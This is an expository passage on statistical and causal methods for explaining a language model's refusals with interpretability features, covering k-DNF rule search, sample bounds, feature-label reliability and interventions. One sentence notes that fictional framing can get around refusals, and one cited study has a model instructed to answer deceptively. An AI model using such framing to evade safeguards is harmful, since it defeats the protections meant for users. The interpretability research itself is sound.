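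Sparsity can shorten the search without weakening the guarantee. If 50 features are active on each prompt, the program only has to count 1,225 pairs of active features per prompt, or about 12 billion in total, which takes minutes. Terms with negations need no separate search, because the number of prompts with A ∧ ¬B is the number with A minus the number with A ∧ B, and the number with neither feature follows from the counts for A, B and A ∧ B. Triples would require counting 19,600 combinations per prompt, or about 280 billion in total, which is feasible if the program can store the counts.

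How much time this shortcut saves depends on how the investigator pools the features. If 2,000 features are active somewhere in a typical prompt, each prompt contains about two million active pairs, and checking all pairs directly is about as fast. Masked values also complicate the subtraction, since a feature that isn't recorded as active may have an unknown value. The program then has to count pairs with masked features separately, which works well only if few features are masked.

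A frequency threshold removes rare features, and the investigator can calculate how much of an explanation this could lose. Suppose the best explanation has three terms and a plausibility of 5%, and the investigator drops every term that holds on fewer than 0.17% of prompts. Together, the dropped terms cover at most about 0.5% of prompts, a tenth of the plausibility. Any term that requires a rare feature to be active is also rare, so the program can drop the feature without listing its terms.

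Dropping the negations of rare features is riskier. In A ∧ ¬B, a rare feature B may be active on exactly the prompts where A fails. Without ¬B, each of the three terms could gain exceptions on up to 0.17% of all prompts. Since the explanation holds on only 5% of prompts, its error rate could rise by as much as ten percentage points. If 4,000 of the features are common, dropping the negations of the rare ones reduces the number of pairs from 208 million to 32 million.

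Preselecting features reduces the search the most. An investigator who keeps only 200 features has about 80,000 pairs and 10.6 million triples to test. But the guarantee is then relative only to the best explanation that uses those 200 features, which may be much worse than the best one overall.

As with W and I earlier, judging features one at a time can miss the ones that matter. Two features can matter together even when each looks unrelated to the output on its own. Suppose the model refuses 120 of 1,000 prompts. Features A and B each hold on 100 prompts, 12 of which the model refuses. These 12 are the same for both features, and A and B occur together on no other prompts. Each feature alone has a refusal rate of 12%, the same as the overall rate, but the model refuses every prompt where A ∧ B holds.

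The investigator should also choose the features on a set of prompts separate from those used for learning. The bound then has to cover only the 80,000 remaining pairs, rather than every pair that could have been selected, and the learning step needs about 6.4 million prompts instead of ten million.

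## What a found explanation shows about the model

Suppose the search returns (W ∧ I) ∨ S as an explanation of the refusals. An investigator could read several claims into this result, but the theorem supports only some of them.

| Claim | Does the guarantee support it? |
|---|---|
| When a record proves a term of the rule, the model usually refuses | Yes, for prompts from the sampled distribution and with the same masking, if the error bound is low enough |
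| The rule is true on at least a certain share of prompts | Yes, if the background rules are true |
| When the rule is true, the model usually refuses | Only if the mask hides few exceptions |
| If the search fails, no k-DNF over this alphabet would have met the targets | Yes, for stricter targets |
| The rule accounts for all refusals | No |
| No other rule does as well | No |
| The rule will hold for other kinds of prompt | No |
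| The features mean what their labels say | No |
| The features cause the refusals | No, this takes an experiment on the model |

### Provable cases and true cases

Let p be the fraction of prompts where some term is provable, and q the fraction where the rule is true. If the background rules are true, everything provable is true, so q is at least p. By the theorem, p is at least (1 − γ)μ, so q is too. If some background rule fails on a fraction β of prompts, q is at least p − β.

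The error rate doesn't carry over in this way. Let e be the error rate among the provable cases, and assume that the log always records whether the model refused. Errors on provable cases then make up a fraction ep of all prompts. On a further fraction q − p, the rule is true but not provable, and the model may have refused all of those prompts or none of them. The error rate among the true cases therefore lies between

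ep/q and (ep + q − p)/q.

If nothing relevant is masked, p equals q and both limits equal e.

In the ten prompts worked by hand, the rule about firearms makes (W ∧ I) ∨ S provable on five, and the model refused all five. If the hidden values are I = 1 on prompt 2 and S = 0 on prompt 7, the explanation is true on six prompts, and the model answered one of them. The error rate is then zero on the prompts where the explanation is provable, but 1 in 6, the upper limit of the range, on the prompts where it is true.

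The range of possible error rates can be wide even when values are hidden at random. In the invented data on 1,000 prompts, the explanation is true on 100 prompts and wrong on three of those. If each of W, I and S is missing from a random 30% of records, the explanation is provable on about 61 of the 100, with an average error rate of 2.4% on those 61. The formula then gives a range of 1.5% to about 40%, while the true rate is 3%. The measured rate is slightly too low because all three exceptions satisfy W ∧ I, which takes two visible features to prove, whereas S takes only one.

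The investigator doesn't know q but can still compute a worst case. Some records are unresolved, meaning they neither prove nor refute the rule. At worst, the rule is true on every unresolved prompt the model answered and false on every one it refused. If the unresolved prompts it answered make up a fraction a of all prompts, the error rate on true cases is at most (ep + a)/(p + a). In the ten-prompt example, prompts 2 and 7 are unresolved and answered, so the limit is 2/7, or 29%.

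### Masks that depend on the output

The bias is worst when the mask hides exceptions more often than other cases. Among cases where the rule is true, let v be the fraction that are provable when the model answered, and w the fraction that are provable when it refused. By Bayes' rule, the measured odds of an error are the real odds multiplied by v/w. In the earlier example of selective labelling, v/w was 1/20, so an error rate of 69% appeared to be 10%.

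A probe that abstains on borderline prompts could cause a milder version of this bias. The model is probably more likely to answer a prompt that only hints at a weapon, and the probe is more likely to leave W masked on such a prompt. Suppose the rule is provable in 90% of the cases where it is true and the model refused, but in only 30% of those where it is true and the model answered. A measured error rate of 1% then corresponds to a real rate of about 3%. If the rule were provable only a twentieth as often on exceptions as on other cases, the real rate would be 17%.

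Collecting more records with the same mask doesn't help, because it doesn't change v/w. The investigator has to record all the rule's features on a random sample of prompts and estimate v and w from that sample.

### When the search finds nothing

The search fails if the terms that survive the deletion step together cover less than a fraction μ of the examples. Failure is evidence that no good explanation exists, because one would probably have prevented it. Juba and colleagues don't state this as a separate result, but it follows from their proof.

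Suppose some k-DNF h\* has a provable term in at least a (1 + γ)μ fraction of all records, and both a term of h\* and ¬c are provable in at most a (1 − γ)με fraction. By the earlier argument, in a large enough sample all the terms of h\* very likely survive the deletion step and cover at least μm examples, so the search succeeds. If the search fails, either the sample was unrepresentative or no such h\* exists.

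The argument concerns only one hypothetical formula, so it doesn't need a union bound over millions of terms. By the Chernoff bound, about

m = 3(1 − γ) ln(1/δ) / (γ²με)

examples are enough for γ up to ½, since the risk of insufficient coverage is negligible by comparison. With μ = 5%, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the figures are:

| γ | Examples needed | Plausibility ruled out | With counterexamples in |
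|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36,000 | 7.5% or more | at most 0.025% of records |
| 0.1 | 1.6 million | 5.5% or more | at most 0.045% of records |

The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, although it still determines how long the search takes.

A failed search is a reason to change something, for example by adding features, allowing longer terms or accepting more exceptions. If the search fails on features from layer 10 but succeeds on equally complete records of features from layer 20, then a short condition for the output is available at the later layer but not at the earlier one. A heuristic search can't support this conclusion because it may have missed an explanation at layer 10.

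The result doesn't cover explanations that hold much more often than μ, since the deletion step may remove their terms. For example, a term that holds on 20% of prompts with an error rate of 0.5% has counterexamples in 0.1% of records. With μ = 5% and ε = 1%, the deletion limit is 0.05%, so the search deletes this term even though it is better than the investigator asked for. To rule out such explanations too, the investigator must repeat the search with larger values of μ. These runs can use the same records, but their failure probabilities add up.

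The result also depends on the alphabet. In the ten-prompt table, an investigator without W would be left with S, which covers two prompts, so the search would fail for any target above 20%, even though W ∧ I would still be a good explanation. Masking can also hide a good explanation, since one that is true on 6% of prompts but provable on only 0.6% can't meet a target of 5%. Faulty background rules can make the search fail by themselves. A record that contradicts the rules usually counts against every term, so with the settings above, contradictions in just over 0.05% of records would delete every term.

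With many rare features, the search may never fail, so it can't show that an explanation is missing. In the earlier example with 1,000 sparse features, any two features are active together on only 0.01% of prompts. A pair's counterexamples stay below the limit of 0.05%, so the search won't delete the pair, however much data it uses. Together, the surviving pairs cover almost every prompt, and the search returns a worthless rule.

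### Testing the rule on fresh prompts

Once the search returns a rule, the investigator can measure the rule's error rate on fresh prompts from the same distribution, as with elimination, so the blow-up factor no longer matters.

Suppose the rule holds on n fresh prompts and the model refuses all of them. If the real error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 3/n, that is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. The investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. One failure raises this limit to about 4.7/n, and three failures to about 7.8/n.

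A rule that holds on 5% of prompts needs about 6,000 fresh prompts to produce 300 trials, and finding no errors in those trials puts the error rate below 1%. The corrected search guarantee for a three-term explanation with ε = 1% required 780,000 prompts and only ensured an error rate below 95%. Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, under which the sample gives a good estimate of the error rate of every sufficiently common k-DNF at once, except those whose true error rate is already below that of the best explanation. For 1,000 features, k = 2, μ = 5%, a best error rate of 1% and γ = 0.1, their formula gives a sample size of about a trillion examples.

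The search guarantee is still useful because somebody has to find a rule before anyone can test it. The test works equally well on a rule that came from a decision tree or a guess.

The test can also remove the problem of masked features. A rule with three terms of two literals uses at most six features, and one with 27 such terms uses at most 54, so recording them all on every fresh prompt takes much less work than recording the whole alphabet. The investigator can then count failures among all the prompts where the rule is true, including those where the original log would not have shown that it was true.

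The limit of 3/n applies to a rule the investigator fixed before looking at the test prompts. If the investigator tests 20 rules and reports one with no failures, the union bound allows each rule's limit only a 0.25% chance of being wrong, and the limit becomes about 6/n. If the investigator revises a rule after seeing its failures and tests it again on the same prompts, the limit is no longer valid.

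The same problem arises in choosing a label for a feature. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as machine learning in reverse, where one searches for a concept that matches a given unit instead of a network that matches human labels. They apply the union bound to all candidate concepts. When the score is precision, only the cases where the unit is active count towards the sample size. By their formula, with 10,000 candidates and 1,000 such cases, every measured precision is within about eight percentage points of the true one, at 95% confidence.

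### Other refusals, other rules, other prompts

A rule can score perfectly on fresh prompts without accounting for all refusals. In the invented data, S has no exceptions but covers only 42% of refusals. The other 58% may have unrelated explanations, or none that a short condition can express. An investigator can require the rule to cover a given share of refusals. Zhang and colleagues note that their algorithm then needs only one change, giving blue elements to exactly the examples where the query is true.

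Many rules may also be equally good. If each of six features in a rule has ten near-copies in the alphabet, a million versions of the rule perform almost identically. The algorithm returns one of them, and the choice may depend on chance differences in the sample or on how the program breaks ties. The investigator can check for this by repeating the search on resampled data. Yan and colleagues similarly use resampling to produce a set of possible concepts for a unit, with a statistical guarantee that the set contains the right one.

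A rule that passes the test may also reveal little about what the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that several interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of brain scans found regions predictive of social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. Here, the investigator could compute features from an untrained copy of the network and look for a rule that uses them to predict the trained model's refusals. Such a rule could exist because an untrained network's activations still depend on the words in the prompt. If it predicted refusals as well as the original rule, the original might reflect only which words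 tend to lead to a refusal.

The error rate can also change sharply when the mix of prompts changes. In the invented data, (W ∧ I) ∨ S holds on 100 prompts. Five of these satisfy W ∧ I, have a fictional framing and don't mention self-harm. The model answered three of those five and refused the other 95 prompts. The error rate is 3% only because such fictional prompts are rare. On a website for novelists, where they might make up half of the prompts that satisfy the rule, it would be 30%. Someone trying to get around the refusals could use a fictional framing every time, which would raise the error rate to 60%.

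### Do feature labels hold up on new data?

All these error rates concern bits, so if a feature's label is wrong, an accurate rule becomes a false statement in English.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning that a clear pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular. The sentences that most activated one neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, followed a different pattern in each collection of text. In a set of Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they described events on particular dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections, the neurons checked showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Randomly chosen directions in the activation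 space gave clear-looking patterns about as often as neurons did, in more than 80% of cases.

Labels for sparse autoencoder features are often too broad, even though the features were meant to be cleaner units. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so the quality of the texts doesn't explain the failures. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts on which a feature was active, fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features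 to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. The study excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the features in the widest autoencoders.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how a feature's label can end up too broad. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label will probably mention only "Tom", and it will still score perfectly when tested on the same data. In an informal check, they had language models turn a sample of labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the labels were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A public directory described a feature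 as instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it at all, because it responded to one programming language, Dart.

A broad label affects the error rate much as a mask does. Suppose the rule's bits are 1 on only a fraction s of the prompts that fit its description in words, and never on other prompts. The model may do anything on the remaining prompts that fit the description, so if the rule has error rate e when stated in bits, its error rate when stated in words lies between es and es + 1 − s. For a term with two features of sensitivity 0.86 that miss cases independently, s is 0.74. If the error rate is 1% for the bits, it can then be from 0.7% to 27% for the words.

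Labels can also fail in other languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, on Google's Gemma 3 27B model. He selected features that had a label about content and were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, then presented the same meaning in other forms. At layer 53, the features were inactive in the following shares of cases:

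| Form of the sentence | Feature inactive |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, so Karne treats the size of the gap between these languages and Serbian as an upper limit. But it doesn't favour either Serbian script, and the two Serbian versions differ only in their letters. The labels don't indicate where they fail.

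A missed feature can make a rule cover too little or too much, depending on whether the rule requires the feature to be active or inactive. If the weapon feature W is inactive on a Serbian prompt about weapons, W ∧ I doesn't apply, and the rule covers less. If the fiction feature F is inactive on a Serbian story, ¬F becomes true, and W ∧ I ∧ ¬F wrongly applies to an exception it was supposed to exclude. Small changes in wording can also make a feature inactive. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of how autoencoder features respond to combined phrases, examines features that are active on a noun but become inactive when an adjective is added. It suggests that automatic labels may describe these features somewhat less well.

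The opposite fault is a feature that is also active on things its label doesn't mention. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) scores this separately as "purity". One feature in the study reacted strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. Many Llama 3.1 8B neurons had low purity even though their labels had scored well on the usual test, in which a language model uses the label to predict the neuron's activity. The top tenth on that test had worse average purity than the whole sample. If W has this fault, a reader will see the rule apply to prompts that have nothing to do with weapons.

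An investigator can't rely on a single score to detect both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that tests which generate new text from a label penalise broad ones, while tests on known activating examples penalise narrow ones. Overall accuracy is particularly misleading for rare concepts. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a unit is active on 5% of inputs and the concept occurs in 0.1%. The two agree on 95% of inputs, but the concept is present in only 1.8% of those where the unit is active. *DECODE* (2026) adds that autoencoder features have no correct labels to compare against.

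A low score isn't conclusive either. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a language-model judge limited to 16 tokens of output scored 0.17, no better than chance, on features known to track particular amino acids. With 512 tokens, it scored 0.97 on the same features.

Labels carry real information. Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite texts to remove the property that a label described, and in all twelve of their set-ups the activation of the targeted feature changed more than that of other features. But the evidence is too mixed for an investigator to trust any particular label without checking it.

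The most direct check is to test the rule as a person would read it. People who can't see the activations decide which new prompts mention a weapon and ask for instructions, or mention self-harm, and the investigator counts how many of those prompts the model answers. The limit of 3/n then applies to the rule as written in English. If that rule fails much more often than the same rule computed from the bits, the labels are inaccurate.

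### Is a rule with 27 terms still an explanation?

Juba and colleagues recommend their method for cases where a small, human-readable explanation exists. But the algorithm may return a longer one. With the earlier settings, it could return a list of 27 terms even when a three-term explanation exists.

Such a list can still explain individual refusals well, because usually only a few of its terms are true for any one prompt, and a person can read those and ignore the rest. The list is also easier to check than a classifier that adds up thousands of small weights, since anyone can look up the prompts where a given term was true.

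The 27-term explanation is much less convincing as an account of why the model refuses prompts in general. Few readers could predict from memory whether a new prompt satisfies any of the terms, and the list doesn't show what the terms have in common. The explanation also depends on up to 54 feature labels. If half of all labels are accurate, as in the informal check by Dugan and colleagues, and errors are independent, only about seven of the 27 terms would have two accurate labels.

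The terms near the end of the list also rest on little evidence. In the earlier example, the last 21 terms share at most a tenth of the 8,500 records to be covered, or about 40 each. If a term is provable on only 40 records in 170,000, getting 300 fresh trials takes about 1.3 million prompts. An investigator who can't run that many has another reason to stop after six terms, and could report the number of cases and failures for each term.

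## From a statistical rule to a causal claim

A feature can predict refusals perfectly and still have no influence on them. Suppose a language model detects weapons in an early layer and copies the result into two later features, W and V, so that V equals W on every prompt. The part of the model that produces refusals uses W, but no later part uses V.

In the invented refusal data, (V ∧ I) ∨ S therefore has the same plausibility and error rate as (W ∧ I) ∨ S. It does equally well on fresh prompts, and on any other mix of prompts, because V and W never differ. Telling them apart requires changing the activations while the model is running. If a prompt asks for instructions for building a weapon and doesn't mention self-harm, switching W off should make the model answer, while switching V off has no effect.

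Real models seem to contain features like V. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) consider a sentence that quotes a toxic message in a harassment report. The model may recognise the toxicity but continue with a harmless word such as "removed". In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they identified the features that contribute to a toxicity probe's score and those that contribute to the next token. Removing the features that contribute only to the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contribute only to the next token changed it every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the next token in 25% of cases. They checked only one token, so the toxicity features might still affect what the model writes later.

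### Two ways to use causal knowledge

The abduction papers offer two ways to bring in causal knowledge. The first is to restrict the alphabet, as in Juba's car example. For a network, this means using only features from earlier layers. This excludes effects of the output but not V, which is also in an earlier layer.

Juba and colleagues added the second, which uses a partial causal graph to remove redundant terms. Each attribute is a node. An arrow from x to y means that x may directly affect y, and a missing arrow means that x has no direct effect on y. An investigator who knows nothing about the causes therefore draws arrows in both directions between every pair of nodes.

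The method relies on d-separation, a criterion from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Take any path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A node along the path is a collider if both of its arrows on the path point into it. A set Z of nodes blocks the path if either of these conditions holds:

- Z contains a node on the path that is not a collider.
- The path has a collider, and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants (the nodes one can reach from it by following arrows).

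Z d-separates x from y if it blocks every path between them. Then x and y are independent given Z in every probability distribution compatible with the graph.

In the lecturer's example, the query concerns whether a student attends. The graph also includes whether the student has learned similar material before, majors in maths, is interested in the class and will pass it. Majoring in maths is related to attendance only through earlier learning, so earlier learning d-separates the two. In the term "has learned similar material and majors in maths", the second literal is redundant, and "has learned similar material" is the better term. (The paper names the other literal as the one to keep, but this is a slip, since its own result removes the separated attribute.)

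A term is parsimonious if it has no redundant part, meaning no set of literals that the rest of the term d-separates from the query. The algorithm deletes all terms that are not parsimonious before the filtering and covering steps. This takes on the order of n^(k+1) steps, or about a billion for n = 1,000 features and k = 2.

### Why pruning loses no explanation

Suppose a term t consists of a redundant part s and a remainder t′ that d-separates s from the query c.

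1. Whenever t is true, t′ is true as well, because it has fewer literals. It is therefore at least as plausible as t.
2. Since s and c are independent given t′, Pr[c | t] = Pr[c | s and t′] = Pr[c | t′]. The two terms have the same error rate.
3. If t′ still has a redundant part, we remove that too. Each removal shortens the term, so after at most k rounds we reach a parsimonious term that is at least as plausible as t and has the same error rate.

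If an explanation has no exceptions, we can shorten each of its terms in this way. The shorter terms have no exceptions either, so their disjunction has none, and it holds at least as often as the original explanation.

The result is weaker when the rule has exceptions. The shorter terms hold more often, and they may err on different cases where the original terms erred on the same ones. If each of r terms has an error rate of at most e, the new disjunction's error rate can be as high as r × e. Juba and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming in their main theorem that the best explanation is already parsimonious.

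The proof also concerns whether terms are true, not whether they are provable. Suppose the lecturer knows who attends, but learns the majors only of absent students. "Has learned similar material and majors in maths" is then provable only for absent students, so its measured error rate is zero. The shorter term is provable for many students who attend, so its measured error rate is higher. Pruning removes the longer term. This is probably right, because the zero error rate comes from the mask, but the search may then fail where it would have succeeded without pruning.

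Pruning removes redundant literals, but it can leave in features that have no effect on the output. For example, "the student will pass the class" is a result of attending rather than a cause, but nothing can d-separate it from attendance because an arrow connects them directly. The only way to exclude it is to leave it out of the alphabet. In the refusal example, V ∧ I also survives pruning, because I doesn't d-separate V from the output.

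### The graph of a neural network

An investigator can read a network's causal graph from its architecture, which specifies which parts feed into which. But the graph has too many connections for pruning to be of much use. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so almost every feature can affect the output by a route that avoids any other given feature. In a plain layered network, one complete layer separates the earlier layers from the output, but a layer may contain thousands of units and a term has at most k literals.

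Thresholding can also leave paths open. To block a path through a unit, Z must contain the unit's exact activation. Thresholding keeps only one bit and discards the magnitude, so information can still pass along the path unless the later layers respond only to that bit.

Pruning would not even delete W ∧ V, because W doesn't block every path from V to the refusal. It blocks the path through the early weapon signal, but the prompt influences every feature, so another path runs from V back to the prompt and then forward through S to the refusal. V is redundant next to W because the two are always equal, which the graph doesn't show.

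The same happens with U3 and U1, the higher and lower thresholds on one unit. U1 adds nothing to U3 ∧ U1, but U3 doesn't d-separate U1 from the output. Juba and colleagues give a similar example of a redundant term, "the student turns in Homework 1 and turns in any homework". The second literal follows logically from the first, but a causal graph might not show this. An investigator can find and remove such terms by checking whether one literal follows from the others under the background rules.

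Since V and W are always equal, the investigator can't learn the right causal arrows from the records either. Once one variable is known, the other adds no information about refusals.

### Testing a term by intervention

A direct test is to change the features in a term while the model runs and see whether the output changes. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator can switch a feature off by subtracting its contribution from the activation vector before the remaining layers run. With a probe, the investigator can shift the activation along the probe's direction until the probe's output changes to "no weapon". A sensible value for switching a feature on is one that occurs on real prompts.

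For W ∧ I, there are two sets of prompts to test:

- On refused prompts where both features are on, switching either one off should make the model answer.
- On answered prompts where only one is on, switching on the other should make the model refuse.

If switching off W never changes the output, W adds nothing causally to the term. To test a negated literal such as ¬F, the investigator switches F on for a prompt the model refused and expects the model to answer.

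Both tests need controls. Any large change to the activations might disrupt a refusal, so the investigator should also switch off the same number of randomly chosen features. The reply must also remain coherent, because a garbled reply is no evidence that the weapon feature caused the original refusal, even if it doesn't count as a refusal itself.

### When two terms hold at once

A disjunction makes these tests harder to interpret. In the invented data, ten prompts satisfy both W ∧ I and S. If the model follows the rule exactly, it will still refuse those prompts when only one term is switched off, because the other is enough for a refusal. An investigator who tested only these prompts, one term at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither term matters.

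We therefore need prompts where each term holds alone. In the invented data, W ∧ I holds without S on 50 prompts, 47 of which the model refuses, and S holds without W ∧ I on 40. If the model answered every time when we switched off W on 47 new prompts of the first kind, the earlier limit of 3/n would put the intervention's failure rate below 6.4%.

Longer rules leave fewer prompts on which only one term holds. Suppose a rule has 27 terms and that, when one of them holds, each of the other 26 also holds with probability 10%, independently. That term then holds alone on only about 6% of the prompts where it holds.

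If a term never holds alone, the investigator can switch several terms off together, or start with everything off and switch features on. The following table shows what a model that follows (W ∧ I) ∨ S would do.

| Starting point | Change | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| W, I and S on | W off | refuses |
| W, I and S on | S off | refuses |
| W, I and S on | W and S off | answers |
| W, I and S off | W on | answers |
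| W, I and S off | W and I on | refuses |
| W, I and S off | S on | refuses |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove a general version of this for methods that search for circuits. "Noising" starts from a normal run and corrupts parts of it, while "denoising" starts from a corrupted run and restores parts. Noising can recover every input of an AND but not of an OR, and denoising does the reverse. Most existing methods use noising, so they tend to miss parts of disjunctions. Testing every combination of components would find them, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, so Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising instead.

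They also report that ORs in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function. A backup for W ∧ I might lie outside the rule, so switching W off could leave the refusal in place even if the model normally uses W. The 23 refusals that the rule doesn't cover suggest other conditions also trigger refusals, and some of these may be present when W ∧ I holds. A null result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

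### How often do predictive features have an effect?

Several recent studies have compared statistical and interventional evidence for the same model. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for a direction in Llama 2 7B that represents a person's birth year. They used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and read the predicted decade from the model's next digit. To test a direction, they replaced one person's activation along it with that of someone born in another year. The intervention error is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the model's new prediction and the second person's decade.

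| How they chose the direction | Error in decoding birth year | Intervention error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Training on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The direction that decoded birth year best had no useful effect, since the intervention error without any change is also 13.7. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, decoded less well but did much better on interventions. Emneby and colleagues explain this with a formula for the weight that a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations:

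weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0. A direction with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001 then gets a weight of 10, while one with variance 10 and covariance 1 gets only 0.1. With the penalty used for Llama, λ/n is 1.25, and the weights become 0.0008 and 0.09. (The variances and covariances here are invented.)

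The Llama probes were fitted and scored on the same prompts, so overfitting may account for some of their low decoding error. But the same pattern appeared in a small transformer where the data included every possible sequence up to length eight, so there was no sampling noise. The ridge penalty was chosen to give the lowest intervention error, which favours ridge in this comparison. The result means that an intervention testing W may fail because of the probe's direction, even if the model uses information about weapons.

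Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made a similar comparison for individual autoencoder features. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 in each ranking shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

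The gap was smaller on held-out data (12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones). The gap also depends on the probe ranking, which ignored how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing the same number of features changed 17.6% of answers instead of 6.1%. Statistical evidence is therefore useful for finding candidates, but most features that look statistically relevant have little effect.

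The layer also matters. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features in Gemma 2 models on how well they match the tokens that activate them (input score) and how strongly they promote related tokens (output score). Few features scored high on both. A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" but could not steer the text towards that topic. A feature in layer 22 with an input score of zero reliably made the model write about hair. Filtering out features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark.

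Drawing the alphabet from early layers avoids near-copies of the output, but features in those layers tend to have low output scores. A feature with a low score may still influence refusals, because the score only measures an effect on particular tokens, and an early feature may act through many later steps. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* also found, in 2026 experiments with several methods and tasks, that choosing features only by their correlation with behaviour was not the best way to steer a model.

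Interventions can also have different effects in models with the same kind of probe evidence. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes could read spatial information in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening on a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon. In BAGEL the effect was −7.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and intervening on 16 directions at once didn't produce a selective effect either.

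### Do interventions create unnatural activations?

An intervention may put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce, and we may then learn little from its response about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that this is common. For example, if natural activations fill a disc, combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc. Only a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes avoids this, because every combination of values in it occurs naturally.

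They construct a small network in which this is misleading. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second of three hidden units, but never the third. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to either of the two class B inputs makes the network output A, as intended, but for one of them it does so only through the third unit. In an extended version of the network, the same change produces A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others.

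Some unnatural states are harmless. A change in directions that later layers don't use has no effect on the output. If later layers depend only on the sign of a value, then a value of unusual size with the right sign is also harmless. But whether a change matters depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the output may still alter the steps in between.

Investigators can also try to keep altered activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues trained the intervention to resemble averages of natural activations that have the desired values. In a synthetic task, this reduced the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy. They also reduced it in a seven-billion-parameter language model, but note that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The same caution applies to the results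 of Tiwari and colleagues, even though removing shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length on average and the model still gave a valid true-or-false answer every time.

The background rules can identify some impossible states. Switching U3 on while U1 is off contradicts the rule "if U3 then U1". If an autoencoder allows at most 32 active features per token and 32 are already active, the investigator must switch one off to switch another on. Rewriting the prompt avoids unnatural activations altogether, but it usually changes many features at once, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to W.

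Another reply is that an explanation can be useful even if the intervention is unnatural. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dispute. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interventions may activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model. Their reply defends a claim about control, but not one about how the model normally produces its refusals.

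### Several mechanisms can fit the same rule

A rule may not identify the mechanism even if it passes every test on the features it contains. For example, (W ∧ I) ∨ S is equivalent to (W ∨ S) ∧ (I ∨ S). A network could compute W ∧ I first and then combine it with S, or it could compute the two ORs and then combine them. Both versions give the same output for every setting of W, I and S, so interventions on these three features can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to find and change the intermediate values.

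Méloux and colleagues show that even this may not settle the question. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as an arrangement of logic gates. They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

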